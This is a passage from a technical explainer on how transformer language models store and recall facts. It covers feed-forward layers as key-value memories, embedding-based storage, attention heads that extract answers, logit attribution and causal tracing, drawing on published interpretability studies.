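### Neurons as keys and values

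In the key-value reading, a neuron's input weights $w_n$ are its key and its output vector $u_n$ is its value. The layer multiplies the value by the neuron's response to an incoming vector $x$, $\sigma(w_n^\top x)$, and adds the result to the residual stream. The response is often zero when $w_n^\top x$ is negative.

Suppose attention has already brought the name "Merkel" to the final position of the prompt about her mother tongue. Three neurons match the vector at that position with strengths of 3, 0.5 and −2, so their coefficients are 3, 0.5 and 0, and the layer adds $3u_1 + 0.5u_2$. If $u_1$ has a dot product of 2 with the unembedding vector for "German" and $u_2$ has one of −1, the layer directly changes the logit for "German" by $6 - 0.5 = 5.5$, though later layers may still alter the result.

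*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) proposed this reading and tested it on a trained language model. The study looked for patterns shared by the training passages that activated a key most strongly. Keys in lower layers tended to match shallow patterns, while keys in upper layers matched more semantic ones. The values made certain next tokens more likely, and these were tokens that tend to follow the key's pattern, especially in the upper layers. Values in lower layers are probably harder to interpret this way because many later layers still process their output.

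Geva and colleagues also found that a feed-forward layer combines many of these memories in its output instead of returning just one, and that later layers refine the result.

Most current models use a gated version of the layer, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights, $a_n$ and $g_n$, and the layer's output is

$$m(x) = \sum_n \left(a_n^\top x\right)\, \sigma\left(g_n^\top x\right) u_n$$

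The key-value interpretation still applies, but a coefficient can now be strongly negative. If $a_n^\top x = -2$ and the gate equals 3, the neuron subtracts six times its value vector, which lowers the logits of the tokens it promotes when the coefficient is positive.

Keys are difficult to interpret in an ordinary model because the vector they are matched against already mixes the current token with context from earlier layers. *MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a transformer whose feed-forward layers receive only the current token's original embedding. Each of these layers then has only one possible output per vocabulary token, so a lookup table can replace it after training. In a model with 1 billion weights, similar tokens activated similar keys, with recognisable clusters for personal names, places and punctuation.

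This design also limits what the feed-forward layers can store. At the word "is", they add the same vector whether the prompt is about Merkel or Macron, so any association that depends on a combination of tokens has to involve attention. The design performed worse than a conventional transformer, but Jaiswal and colleagues narrowed the gap by giving some of the feed-forward weights contextual input again.

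### The resemblance to attention

Leaving out the scaling factor and the output matrix, attention at position $i$ has nearly the same form as a feed-forward layer:

$$\text{attention: } \sum_{j \le i} \text{softmax}_j\left(q_i^\top k_j\right) v_j \qquad\qquad \text{feed-forward: } \sum_n \sigma\left(w_n^\top x\right) u_n$$

Attention and feed-forward layers both compare a vector with a set of keys and add up the matching values. Attention computes its keys and values from the prompt, so their number grows with the text. A feed-forward layer's keys and values are learned in training, and their number is fixed. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 had already pointed out this resemblance.

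Softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1, so two equally good matches get at most half the weight each, and attention always returns some value even if no key matches well. Feed-forward neurons respond independently, so two good matches can both contribute fully, and the layer can add almost nothing if no key matches.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues merged feed-forward and attention layers in 2019 by giving attention layers a fixed set of trained keys and values alongside those computed from the prompt. The merged model worked, but *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* points out that this is little evidence of what the feed-forward layers in a standard transformer do.

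Comparing, weighting and adding up can retrieve something from the prompt or something learned in training, so there is no sharp line between attention as an operation and memory as a function. Whether the keys and values are activations or weights matters more to the question of storage than that distinction. An attention head can use both, because it retrieves values from the prompt and its OV matrix may add a learned association to them.

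The resemblance extends to any linear layer trained by gradient descent, including an OV matrix. Each training step adds an outer product of an error signal $\delta_t$ and the input $x_t$ that the layer received, so the trained layer computes

$$W x = W_0\, x + \sum_t \delta_t \left(x_t^\top x\right)$$

This is attention without a softmax, where the keys are past training inputs and the values are error signals. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* uses this form to connect predictions to training data. In principle, it shows how much each training input contributes to a layer's output, if the inputs and error signals were saved.

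### Whether single neurons hold single facts

In the simplest version of the key-value reading, each fact has its own neuron. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai and colleagues tied facts to individual neurons and used those neurons to edit a model's output. If facts were generally stored this way, researchers could trace "German" to a handful of neurons.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, object that storing each fact in its own neuron uses too many weights. In a model of width 4,096, a neuron's key and value together have 8,192 weights. Choosing one answer out of 65,536 takes 16 bits, which would need only 8 weights at the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. One neuron per fact would use about a thousand times as many weights as necessary. A neuron could instead help store many facts, but changing it would then affect all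 of them.

The results of editing experiments also have another possible explanation. If strengthening a neuron makes "German" a more likely answer to the question about Merkel, the neuron might store something about her, or it might promote the word "German" in many contexts, including after "translated from the". To tell these apart, an experimenter has to test other questions about Merkel and other prompts where "German" is a plausible next word.

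If facts are spread over many neurons, a different set of directions might separate them better. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. A transcoder similarly learns to imitate a whole feed-forward layer, with only a few of its own neurons active at a time. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the feed-forward layers' own neurons in five models and compared them with whichever sparse autoencoders and transcoders were available for those models. Some of their results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B were:

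| Test (higher is better) | Original neurons | Sparse autoencoder | Untrained layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting properties of a text from a few features | 0.827 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Predicting when a feature is active from a description of it | 0.710 | 0.782 | 0.679 |
| Separating two correlated features, such as gender and profession | 0.041 | 0.170 | 0.004 |
| Changing one chosen attribute of an entity | 0.012 | 0.002 | not tested |

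The sparse autoencoder has only a small advantage in the top two rows, and untrained layers score nearly as well there, so these tests probably measure in part how much information about the words passes through any network. The bottom row bears more directly on facts, because it tests whether edits can change one attribute, such as Japan's capital, without changing another, such as its continent. Edits to either kind of feature almost never changed the chosen attribute. They left other attributes alone in over 95% of cases, which is unsurprising because most edits had no effect.

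One of the researchers also inspected 50 features of each kind without knowing where they came from. Of the original neurons, 36 had no clear pattern, 8 responded to a concept and 6 responded to something superficial, such as a particular word. The sparse autoencoder's features split almost the same way, with 35, 9 and 6. Of the transcoder's features, 23 had no clear pattern. Most of the original neurons in this sample weren't interpretable, even though they may be nearly as interpretable as the alternatives.

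The different methods also found different features. Of the 9,216 value vectors in the feed-forward layer, 41% had no close counterpart among the transcoder's 16,384 directions, and 66% of the transcoder's directions had none in the layer. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had split mixed neurons into simpler parts or its training had produced features that the original layer doesn't have. Tracing an answer to a transcoder feature therefore doesn't yet show that the feature is stored in the model's weights.

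### Building a layer that stores facts

Researchers can also choose a feed-forward layer's weights directly, which shows what the layer can store without having to interpret a trained one. The construction by Nichani and colleagues stores facts this way, but it uses many more weights than a trained layer needs. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes a construction that uses fewer. MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, is another name for the feed-forward layer.

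Dugan and colleagues start with a gated layer and set its gate vectors $g_n$ at random. The gate values are then known for every input, so the output depends linearly on the remaining input weights $a_n$. Getting one output coordinate right for $F$ facts means solving $F$ linear equations. With $h$ neurons of width $d$, these equations normally have a solution if $dh$ is at least $F$. Doing this for all $d$ coordinates would take roughly $dF$ weights, so they compress each answer vector to a few coordinates with a random projection, store only those, and expand them again with a final matrix. The projection roughly preserves the angles between vectors, so the correct answer still scores highest. With $|V|$ possible answers, about $\log |V|$ coordinates are enough, for a total of about $F \log |V|$ weights. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

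This count assumes that the answer vectors are well spread out. Tightly clustered answers need more coordinates, and writing the correct answer's own vector can give the wrong result. Suppose the correct answer has the vector $(1, 0)$ and another answer has $(2, 0)$. If the layer writes $(1, 0)$, the correct answer scores 1 and the other scores 2, so the layer‎ picks the wrong one. If it writes $(-1, 0)$, the scores are −1 and −2, and the correct answer scores higher. The constructed layers used 5 to 150 times fewer weights than those of Nichani and colleagues, but layers trained by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer than the constructed layers.

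Garcia and colleagues found a simpler construction that returns approximately

$$m(x) \approx \sum_i u_{f(i)} \left(k_i^\top x\right)^2$$

where $k_i$ is the key vector for fact $i$ and $u_{f(i)}$ is the vector for its answer. This is the outer-product memory from the previous section with the overlaps squared. They focused on the margin, which is the correct answer's score minus the highest wrong score. For $F$ facts with randomly spread vectors and $m$ neurons, the smallest margin is at least

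$$1 - C \sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m d}}$$

for some constant $C$. It stays positive if $md$, which is proportional to the number of weights, grows in line with $F \log F$.

In the earlier example with three capitals, squaring the overlaps gives Paris a score of $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$ for the France vector. Tokyo also scores 0.36, so the margin is zero. Cubing the overlaps raises the margin to 0.272. A layer inside a transformer needs some margin because attention usually delivers a mixture that includes traces of other tokens, not the exact vector for France.

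Garcia and colleagues tested this with prompts that contained one relevant token among meaningless ones. They placed feed-forward layers of increasing width after a separately trained attention layer. The feed-forward layer alone answered correctly as soon as all its margins were positive, but the whole model reached the same accuracy only once those margins were well above zero.

They also proved that any feed-forward layer can be rewritten exactly as a memory whose entries are input-output examples. The proof requires enough varied examples, but they can be unrelated to the layer's training because the layer itself produces their outputs. Rewriting a trained layer as a list of facts therefore doesn't show that it learned those facts as separate entries.

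### Checking whether the model uses the layer

A transformer that contains a fact-storing layer might not use it and might instead learn the same facts in its attention weights. To test for this, Dugan and colleagues insert a feed-forward layer that already stores a set of facts, keep its weights fixed, and train the rest of the transformer to answer questions about those facts. They then replace the layer with one that stores different facts and repeat the questions. If the answers change to match the new layer, the transformer is using that layer rather than facts stored elsewhere, such as in attention. They call the share of answers that are correct after the replacement "fact-adaptive accuracy".

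One-layer transformers reached over 99% on this test with both constructed and trained layers. But Dugan and colleagues had removed the residual connections and fixed attention's OV matrix so that it passes vectors on unchanged, which left attention little opportunity to store the facts itself. The result therefore shows that a transformer can learn to use a separate memory under these conditions, but not which part would store the facts under ordinary training.

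Layers that stored more facts were harder for the transformer to use. Dugan and colleagues measured usability as fact-adaptive accuracy divided by the share of facts the layer stores. If a layer stores 90% of the facts and the transformer answers 72% correctly, usability is 0.8. Usability tended to be low in layers whose output changed sharply with small changes in input. Storing facts more densely seems to require such sharp changes, so a layer's capacity measured in isolation may overstate how much a model can retrieve from it.

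Replacing the layer can also edit facts. Garcia and colleagues tested this in a one-layer transformer trained on invented sentences about books and their authors. They scored edits on whether the changed facts came out right, the other facts stayed the same, and the changes carried over to rephrased prompts. With 10% of the facts changed, replacing the layer scored 0.999, while AlphaEdit, the best of the methods that adjust existing weights, scored 0.550. Perplexity on other words rose by only 2%.

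The comparison favours replacement because the model learned from the start to work with an exchangeable memory. Making the new layer also requires a complete list of the facts it should store, and no such list exists for an ordinary language model. Garcia and colleagues note that their analysis covers only constructed layers in single-layer transformers. In a deep model, several layers may hold parts of a fact, and replacing one would change the input to every later layer.

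### When the facts are in the embeddings

Basareh and colleagues found that a small transformer can keep most of its facts in the embeddings. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could work. In this account, a subject's embedding already contains its attributes, and the feed-forward layer only selects the one requested in the prompt.

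Suppose the embedding for "Merkel" has one block of numbers for her birthplace, Hamburg, and another for her mother tongue, German. When the prompt is about her mother tongue, the relation token adds a large negative number to every entry in the birthplace block. The non-linearity then sets those entries to zero, leaving only the block for German. The same feed-forward weights work for every person, so they don't need to contain any facts about Merkel.

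For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that an embedding width proportional to $R \log N$ is enough, with a small feed-forward network as the selector. Attention can be the selector instead, with one head per relation and no feed-forward layer. Both versions store the facts in the embeddings. The total number of weights is about the same as in a model that stores the facts in its layers, because each subject still needs its own long vector.

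To see whether training finds this solution, they trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. In one version the embeddings could change during training, and in the other the input embeddings stayed at their random starting values, as in the theory of Nichani and colleagues. The two versions differed in several ways:

| Observation | Trained embeddings | Fixed random embeddings |
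|---|---|---|
| Smallest width tested that recalled all facts for 16 relations | 128 | 512 |
| Growth of the required width with the number of subjects | logarithmic | power law |
| Reading attributes from a subject's embedding with a linear map | nearly perfect | chance level |
| Errors that gave another attribute of the same subject, at about 57% accuracy | 84% | 39% |

At a width of 128, the embedding table has 524,288 weights. The 65,536 facts amount to about 690,000 bits, or 1.3 bits per weight, so by Allen-Zhu and Li's measurement the table alone could hold them all.

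The errors in the bottom row came from models too small to learn everything. When several attributes share too few dimensions, the selector may pass on the wrong one. Such a model might answer "Hamburg" when asked for Merkel's mother tongue. A memory that looks up each combination of subject and relation separately should be less likely to make this mistake.

Ravfogel and colleagues also ran the reverse of Dugan and colleagues' replacement test. They kept the trained feed-forward layer, drew a new set of random facts, and gave each subject a new embedding that encoded its new attributes. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training, so the layer had learned to select attributes from the embeddings and did not store the facts itself.

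The two tests locate facts in different parts of the model, but they don't contradict each other, because where a small transformer stores facts depends largely on which weights are available to store them. Dugan and colleagues put the facts in the feed-forward layer before training the rest of the model, while in Ravfogel and colleagues' test, training stored them in the embeddings.

### Linear decoding in large models

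The embedding account can't apply directly to a large language model. The model splits most names into several tokens, so it has no single embedding for "Angela Merkel" that could hold her attributes. But earlier layers could assemble a similar vector at the last token of her name, and later layers could select attributes from it.

Work on linear relation decoding provides some support for this. Hernandez and colleagues showed in 2023 that, for some relations, one linear map plus a constant can stand in for much of the model's computation:

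$$o \approx W_r\, s + b_r$$

Here $s$ is the hidden vector at the subject, $o$ is the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the attribute, and $W_r$ and $b_r$ depend only on the relation. The map for "mother tongue" should therefore work for both Merkel and Macron. Hernandez and colleagues estimated the map from the model's gradients on a few examples.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a linear map could go directly from $s$ to the unembedding vector of the correct answer. They trained maps for facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages in five models of up to 14 billion weights, then tested them on held-out subjects. On an independent set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, tested on three models, the correct answer ranked first in 53 to 55% of cases, compared with 14 to 18% for always giving the most common answer.

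The maps worked best on vectors from about 50 to 80% of the way through the network. For people, the average reciprocal rank of the correct answer (1 if it always comes first) was 0.69 at the best layer and 0.44 for the input embeddings. The input embeddings can't combine the tokens of a full name, so part of that 0.44 probably comes from guesses based on name fragments, such as guessing "Japanese" from "Hiro".

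The rise through the layers fits both accounts. Earlier feed-forward layers may detect Merkel's name and add a vector for "German" to the residual stream. In that case, their weights would store the fact, and a linear map could read the vector. Attention could also have added that vector. Later layers would then only have to select it, as Ravfogel and colleagues describe.

To test the selection step, an experimenter could change only the mother-tongue part of Merkel's vector and check whether the model's answer about her mother tongue changes to match while its answer about her birthplace stays the same. Ravfogel and colleagues ran this kind of experiment in their small models, but their evidence from large models is only correlational. Even a successful result wouldn't show which component's weights supplied the attribute, because the experiment changes only activations.

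## How attention and feed-forward layers recall a fact together

To continue "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German", a model has to combine a name and a relation at different positions and produce the answer at a third. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva and colleagues examined how attention and feed-forward layers divide this work in two models, the 48-layer version of GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and the 28-layer GPT-J (6 billion weights). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", followed by "Apple".

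### The three-step account

The resulting account has three steps. Applied to the Merkel prompt as an illustration, they are:

1. At "Merkel", the last token of the name, early feed-forward layers add many associations with her to the residual stream, such as German, Hamburg and chancellor.
2. Attention brings information about the relation, "mother tongue", to the final position, "is".
3. In later layers, attention heads at "is" attend to "Merkel" and write "German".

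The evidence for the order of events comes from attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another in chosen layers. In every head of those layers, the experimenter sets the attention score between the two positions to minus infinity before the softmax. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the later position receives nothing from the earlier one. Geva and colleagues blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in one layer may get through in the next.

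Blocking attention from the final position to the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Within the subject, the last token mattered most. GPT-2 usually still gave the correct answer when it could attend to that token but not to the others in the name.

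Part of the 60% drop is unrelated to factual recall. GPT-style models depend heavily on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is, and the subject often comes first. When Geva and colleagues left attention to the first token unblocked, blocking attention to the subject caused a drop of at most 40%, though the two stages were still visible.

The Merkel prompt mentions the relation before the subject. For prompts in this order, subject information reached the final position in the same range of layers, but blocking the relation had a larger effect, spread over more layers. This order also lets the vector at "Merkel" draw on "mother tongue" while the model is still building that vector. When the subject comes first, the model has to add associations to the subject's vector without information about which one the prompt will require.

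To see what the subject's vector contains, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, as if it had come from the last layer, and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. In GPT-J, the tokens for Joe Montana included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". They then counted how many of the 50 also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the subject's input embeddings scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. The measure is generous, because over 1,000 tokens per subject counted as matches, and many of those are related words rather than attributes.

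Most of the added associations depended on feed-forward layers. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at the subject's last token reduced the share by about 88% in GPT-2. Doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

For the last step, Geva and colleagues checked which token each attention layer promoted most at the final position. They counted an extraction event when the model went on to predict that token. At least one attention layer had an extraction event in 68.2% of prompts for GPT-2 and 76.7% for GPT-J. Feed-forward layers at the final position had one in 31.3% and 41% of prompts, respectively, so extraction is more common in attention layers but also happens in feed-forward layers.

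The heads transform the subject's vector as they pass it on. At extraction events in GPT-2, the correct answer ranked about 1,000th on average when read directly from that vector, but first in the output of the attention layer. The heads also rely on the earlier enrichment. Replacing the subject's current vector with one from an early layer lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%.

### Associations in the extracting heads

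A head could move "German" to the top of the list by selecting the language from any subject's vector, as Ravfogel and colleagues describe, without storing anything about Merkel. Or its OV matrix might link the direction for "Merkel" to the direction for "German", in which case the head stores the association.

Geva and colleagues looked for such links in the OV tables described earlier, $W_U W_{OV}^{h} W_E$, which show what a head would promote if it attended to a bare token embedding. For each extraction event, they checked whether the correct answer was among the ten highest entries for any token in the subject's name. At least one head met this test in 30.2% of the events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. For example, one head in GPT-2 linked "iPod" to "Apple".

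These mappings were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least 10% of the prompts. The strongest entries in these heads' tables contained hundreds of associations. One of the seven linked Helsinki to Finnish, Minneapolis to Minnesota and Chicago to Illinois, and another linked Dublin to Irish and Norwegian to Oslo.

These associations are strong evidence against the idea that attention only moves information while feed-forward layers store it. They are semantic, ordinary training produced them, and they occur in heads that promote correct answers on real prompts. Hundreds of sensible pairs in a few heads would also be hard to explain as accidents of the projection.

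This is much weaker evidence that any particular fact comes from those weights. The tables leave out what previous layers do to a head's input, and some of the matches depend only on fragments of names. For Philippus van Limborch, the matching entry linked "van" to "Amsterdam", which would fit many other Dutch names equally well. A search through many heads will also find some matches by chance, and repeating the search with subjects and answers paired at random would show how many.

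Even a real match doesn't show that the model needs it, because the enriched vector may already supply the same answer. To test this, an experimenter would have to remove only that association from the head's OV matrix and see whether the answer changes. The absence of a match doesn't rule out storage either, because an OV matrix could store an association with the enriched vector for Merkel that doesn't appear in the table for bare embeddings.

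A different test uses the vectors that heads actually receive. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) passed enriched subject vectors from Pythia-2.8B through the OV matrices of individual heads. One head returned "basketball" for Michael Jordan, "soccer" for David Beckham, "tennis" for Roger Federer and "fight" for the Colosseum. A head that stored a list of athletes and their sports would have no obvious reason to return "fight" for the Colosseum, so this head seems to select a type of attribute from whatever vector it receives. If so, the vector already contains the facts about each athlete, and feed-forward layers probably put them there.

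### Measuring each contribution to the answer

Direct logit attribution measures how much each component adds to the score of a possible answer. It works because the final vector is a sum of the initial embedding and the outputs of all heads and feed-forward layers. Let $o_c$ be the output of component $c$ at the final position and $u_t$ the unembedding vector for token $t$. Then

$$\text{DLA}_c(t) = \frac{u_t^\top o_c}{\gamma}, \qquad \text{logit}(t) \approx \sum_c \text{DLA}_c(t)$$

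where $\gamma$ is the scaling factor that the last layer normalisation applied in that run. Treating it as fixed makes the contributions additive.

A head's output is itself a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so Chughtai and colleagues divided its contribution further. With $N$ as the final position,

$$\text{DLA}_h(t) = \sum_{j \le N} \frac{A^h_{Nj}\; u_t^\top W^h_{OV}\, x_j}{\gamma}$$

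Each term belongs to one source token. Suppose that $\gamma = 1$ and, with invented numbers, that a head gives "Merkel" an attention weight of 0.6 and "tongue" a weight of 0.3. If the head's OV matrix turns the vector at "Merkel" into a score of 3 for "German" and the vector at "tongue" into a score of 1, then "Merkel" contributes $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ and "tongue" contributes $0.3 \times 1 = 0.3$.

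The method counts only direct effects. If a head only helps a later head attend to the right place, it may get no credit. A head also keeps full credit for writing "German" even if a later layer removes it.

### Several partial answers added together

Using this method on 106 prompts covering ten relations, Chughtai and colleagues found that Pythia-2.8B usually arrives at an answer by adding up several incomplete ones. They sorted heads by where their support for the correct answer came from:

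- **Subject heads** get more than ten times as much of it from the subject tokens as from the relation tokens. They promote attributes of the subject, including ones that the prompt doesn't ask for.
- **Relation heads** have the opposite ratio. After "has the capital city of", they promote many cities, whichever country the prompt is about.
- **Mixed heads** fall in between and draw on both.

Feed-forward layers at the final position behaved much like relation heads, promoting many possible answers of the requested type without favouring the correct one. This differs from the enrichment that earlier feed-forward layers perform at the subject.

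The following invented logits show how this could produce the answer for Merkel:

| Contribution | German | English | French | chancellor | Hamburg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed heads | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Feed-forward layers | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Total** | **7.0** | **5.0** | **4.4** | **3.0** | **2.3** |

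Taken alone, the subject heads score "chancellor" highest, while the relation heads and the feed-forward layers each score "English" highest. Only the mixed heads score "German" highest, and a softmax of their scores over these five words gives it a probability of just 43%. Adding the scores from all the components raises that to 81%. Without the subject heads, "German" and "English" would tie.

The same thing happens inside a single mixed head. For a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, the relation tokens contributed 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball". The subject tokens added 0.40 to "basketball" and less to "games", which put "basketball" first, at 1.43 against 1.35.

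This is close to the attention-only construction by Nichani and colleagues, and it should have the same weakness when a subject has two attributes of the same type, like Beethoven's places of birth and death. This problem rarely arises for most of the relations Chughtai and colleagues tested, such as sports and countries.

Subject heads supplied 18% of the correct logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feed-forward layers 30%, excluding a few components that lowered it. Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct contribution while leaving its effect on later components in place. The loss rose in every case, by between 11% and 714% depending on the group and the relation. The shares are therefore averages over very different cases. The boundaries between the types of head are also somewhat arbitrary.

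The additive account partly conflicts with the third step described by Geva and colleagues, in which the relation acts as a query that picks out the right attribute. Subject heads in Pythia-2.8B often promoted attributes regardless of the relation. One still promoted "basketball" when the prompt was about which country Michael Jordan was from. Chughtai and colleagues did find heads that attended more to the subject when the prompt was about the attribute they supply, but only a handful, all related to countries.

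Larger models may combine the evidence earlier. In Pythia-6.9B, one head attended only to the relation tokens and still favoured basketball for Jordan and soccer for Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject, this preference disappeared. An earlier head had evidently copied information about the person to the position of the word "sport". Splitting a head's contribution by source token therefore traces it to a position in the prompt, but the information at that position may have come from another word.

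The additive account may also partly explain the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" tend to fail at "B is A". Feed-forward layers add associations at A and attention heads extract B from there, but this process doesn't help the model get from B back to A. Chughtai and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation indirect and suggestive.

### Remembered facts against copied text

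When a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, heads that copy from the prompt (context heads) compete with heads that favour the remembered fact (memory heads). Yu, Merullo and Pavlick studied this in 2023 with false statements about capital cities, using a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reproduces this and related work, reports that weakening a memory head made the model give the true capital less often. Strengthening such heads never raised the share of true answers above 20%.

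*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of facts and 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The smallest GPT-2 model repeated the false answer in 96% of cases, though it completed every one of these sentences correctly without the false statement. At the final position, attention layers contributed more than feed-forward layers to the false answer's lead over the true one.

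Two of the model's 144 heads provided about 70% of the heads' total support for the true answer over the false one. They attended mainly to the false answer, "Google", and lowered its logit, but had little effect on the logit of the true answer, "Apple". Disabling both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised this share to about 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B had a similar effect, starting from 30%.

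Such heads don't need to store a remembered fact to control whether the model outputs it. If the experimenter looks only at the difference between the scores for "Apple" and "Google", logit attribution alone can't distinguish a head that raises one score from a head that lowers the other, because both change the difference in the same way.

Campregher and colleagues confirmed that these heads influence the answer. In their rerun on GPT-2, multiplying the attention by five raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,032 out of 10,000. Changing randomly chosen heads by moderate amounts had no comparable effect. The result also held for introductory words other than "Redefine" and for differently structured sentences, although the best multiplier varied. At a multiplier of 100, true answers almost disappeared because the model produced other words.

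The heads apparently suppress copying in general rather than false statements specifically, which helps only if the text to copy is false. When the opening sentence already contained the true answer, strengthening the same heads made GPT-2 repeat it less often. Its accuracy fell below 90% with a multiplier of five and below 70% with a multiplier of ten.

Many of the true answers also required little recall. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the answer was part of the subject's name, as in a question about which company makes the Google Pixel. With a multiplier of ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of those prompts but only 23% of the others. Fewer of the Pythia-6.9B prompts contained such a hint, and strengthening the heads raised the share of true answers on prompts without one from about 30% to 40%. Suppressing the false answer seems to let the models output some facts they have stored,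 but far fewer than the 50% figure suggests.

The heads' roles also varied with the type of answer. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads favoured the true answer for certain categories and the copied one for others. Two of these heads had an average effect close to zero, so averaging over the whole dataset would hide them. Campregher and colleagues also examined the OV matrix of one strong memory head and found that its main output directions corresponded to words for places and languages. The matrix therefore has semantic content, even though the head mainly acts by suppression in these prompts. Heads in GPT-2 varied less between categories, but comparing two models with different designs can't establish that specialisation grows with size.

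### How the roles develop during training

All these experiments examine finished models. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked the components of OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads, through 40 training snapshots. They compared these snapshots, which run from 20 billion to 838 billion training tokens, with the finished model, which was trained on about 2.7 trillion.

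For 160 facts, they traced each output token back through the network, keeping only connections whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They called a component general if it contributed to tokens throughout the sentences. A relation-answer component contributed mainly to the answers for one or more relations, and a fact-answer component only to the answers for individual facts. The last column below gives the probability that a head kept its role from one snapshot to the next:

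| Role of head | Number early in training | Number late in training | Kept role |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 | 95% |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 | 72% |
| Fact-answer | 11 | 99 | 48% |

The model first relied on general heads and later added specialised ones. The share of heads with any role rose from 11% to 41%. Fact-answer heads changed most, and 29% of them became inactive by the next snapshot. Some of this change may come from the fixed threshold, since a head whose contribution fluctuates around it will seem to gain and lose its role repeatedly.

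Feed-forward layers looked much more stable. All 32 contributed to the answers throughout, and most remained general, though many temporarily became relation-answer components around when accuracy passed 80%. Hakimi and colleagues warn that their method may exaggerate this stability because they applied a threshold of 0.9 to feed-forward layers but 0.1 to heads, and treated each feed-forward layer as one unit. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, and individual neurons could change roles without changing the layer's classification.

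OLMo-7B reached 80% accuracy on questions about places after about 100 billion tokens and on questions about people's names after about 290 billion. Its attention heads kept changing roles long after that. If a model keeps answering correctly while heads start and stop being specific to a fact, it probably doesn't store the fact only in those heads. Feed-forward layers may hold it, or the model may have redundant ways to recall it.

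## What patching and editing show about where facts are

Much of the argument that feed-forward layers store facts goes back to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The paper combines a patching experiment, which traces a correct answer to particular internal vectors, with an editing experiment, which changes the answer by rewriting one weight matrix. Later work applied both methods to newer models and found that neither locates a fact as clearly as it first seemed to.

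### Causal tracing

Causal tracing uses three runs of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the experimenter saves all the internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter keeps the noise but puts back one saved vector, at one position and one layer.

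The indirect effect of the restored vector is the probability it brings back:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Meng and colleagues ran this experiment on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject ("Needle") in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only what the feed-forward layers had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the final position of the prompt, attention mattered more than the feed-forward layers.

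A further test restored the vector at "Needle" but kept the later feed-forward outputs at that token corrupted. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of it. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted instead did not produce this pattern. An early vector for the Space Needle therefore seems to need processing by the middle feed-forward layers before it is useful. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers retrieve properties of the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. This agrees with the three-step account by Geva and colleagues.

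The results also fit another explanation, because the noise removes the Space Needle's identity along with everything the model knows about it. The middle layers might supply "Seattle", or they might only combine "Space" and "Needle" into a vector that identifies the building, leaving a later component to look up the city. The peak would be in the same place either way.

### The rank-one edit

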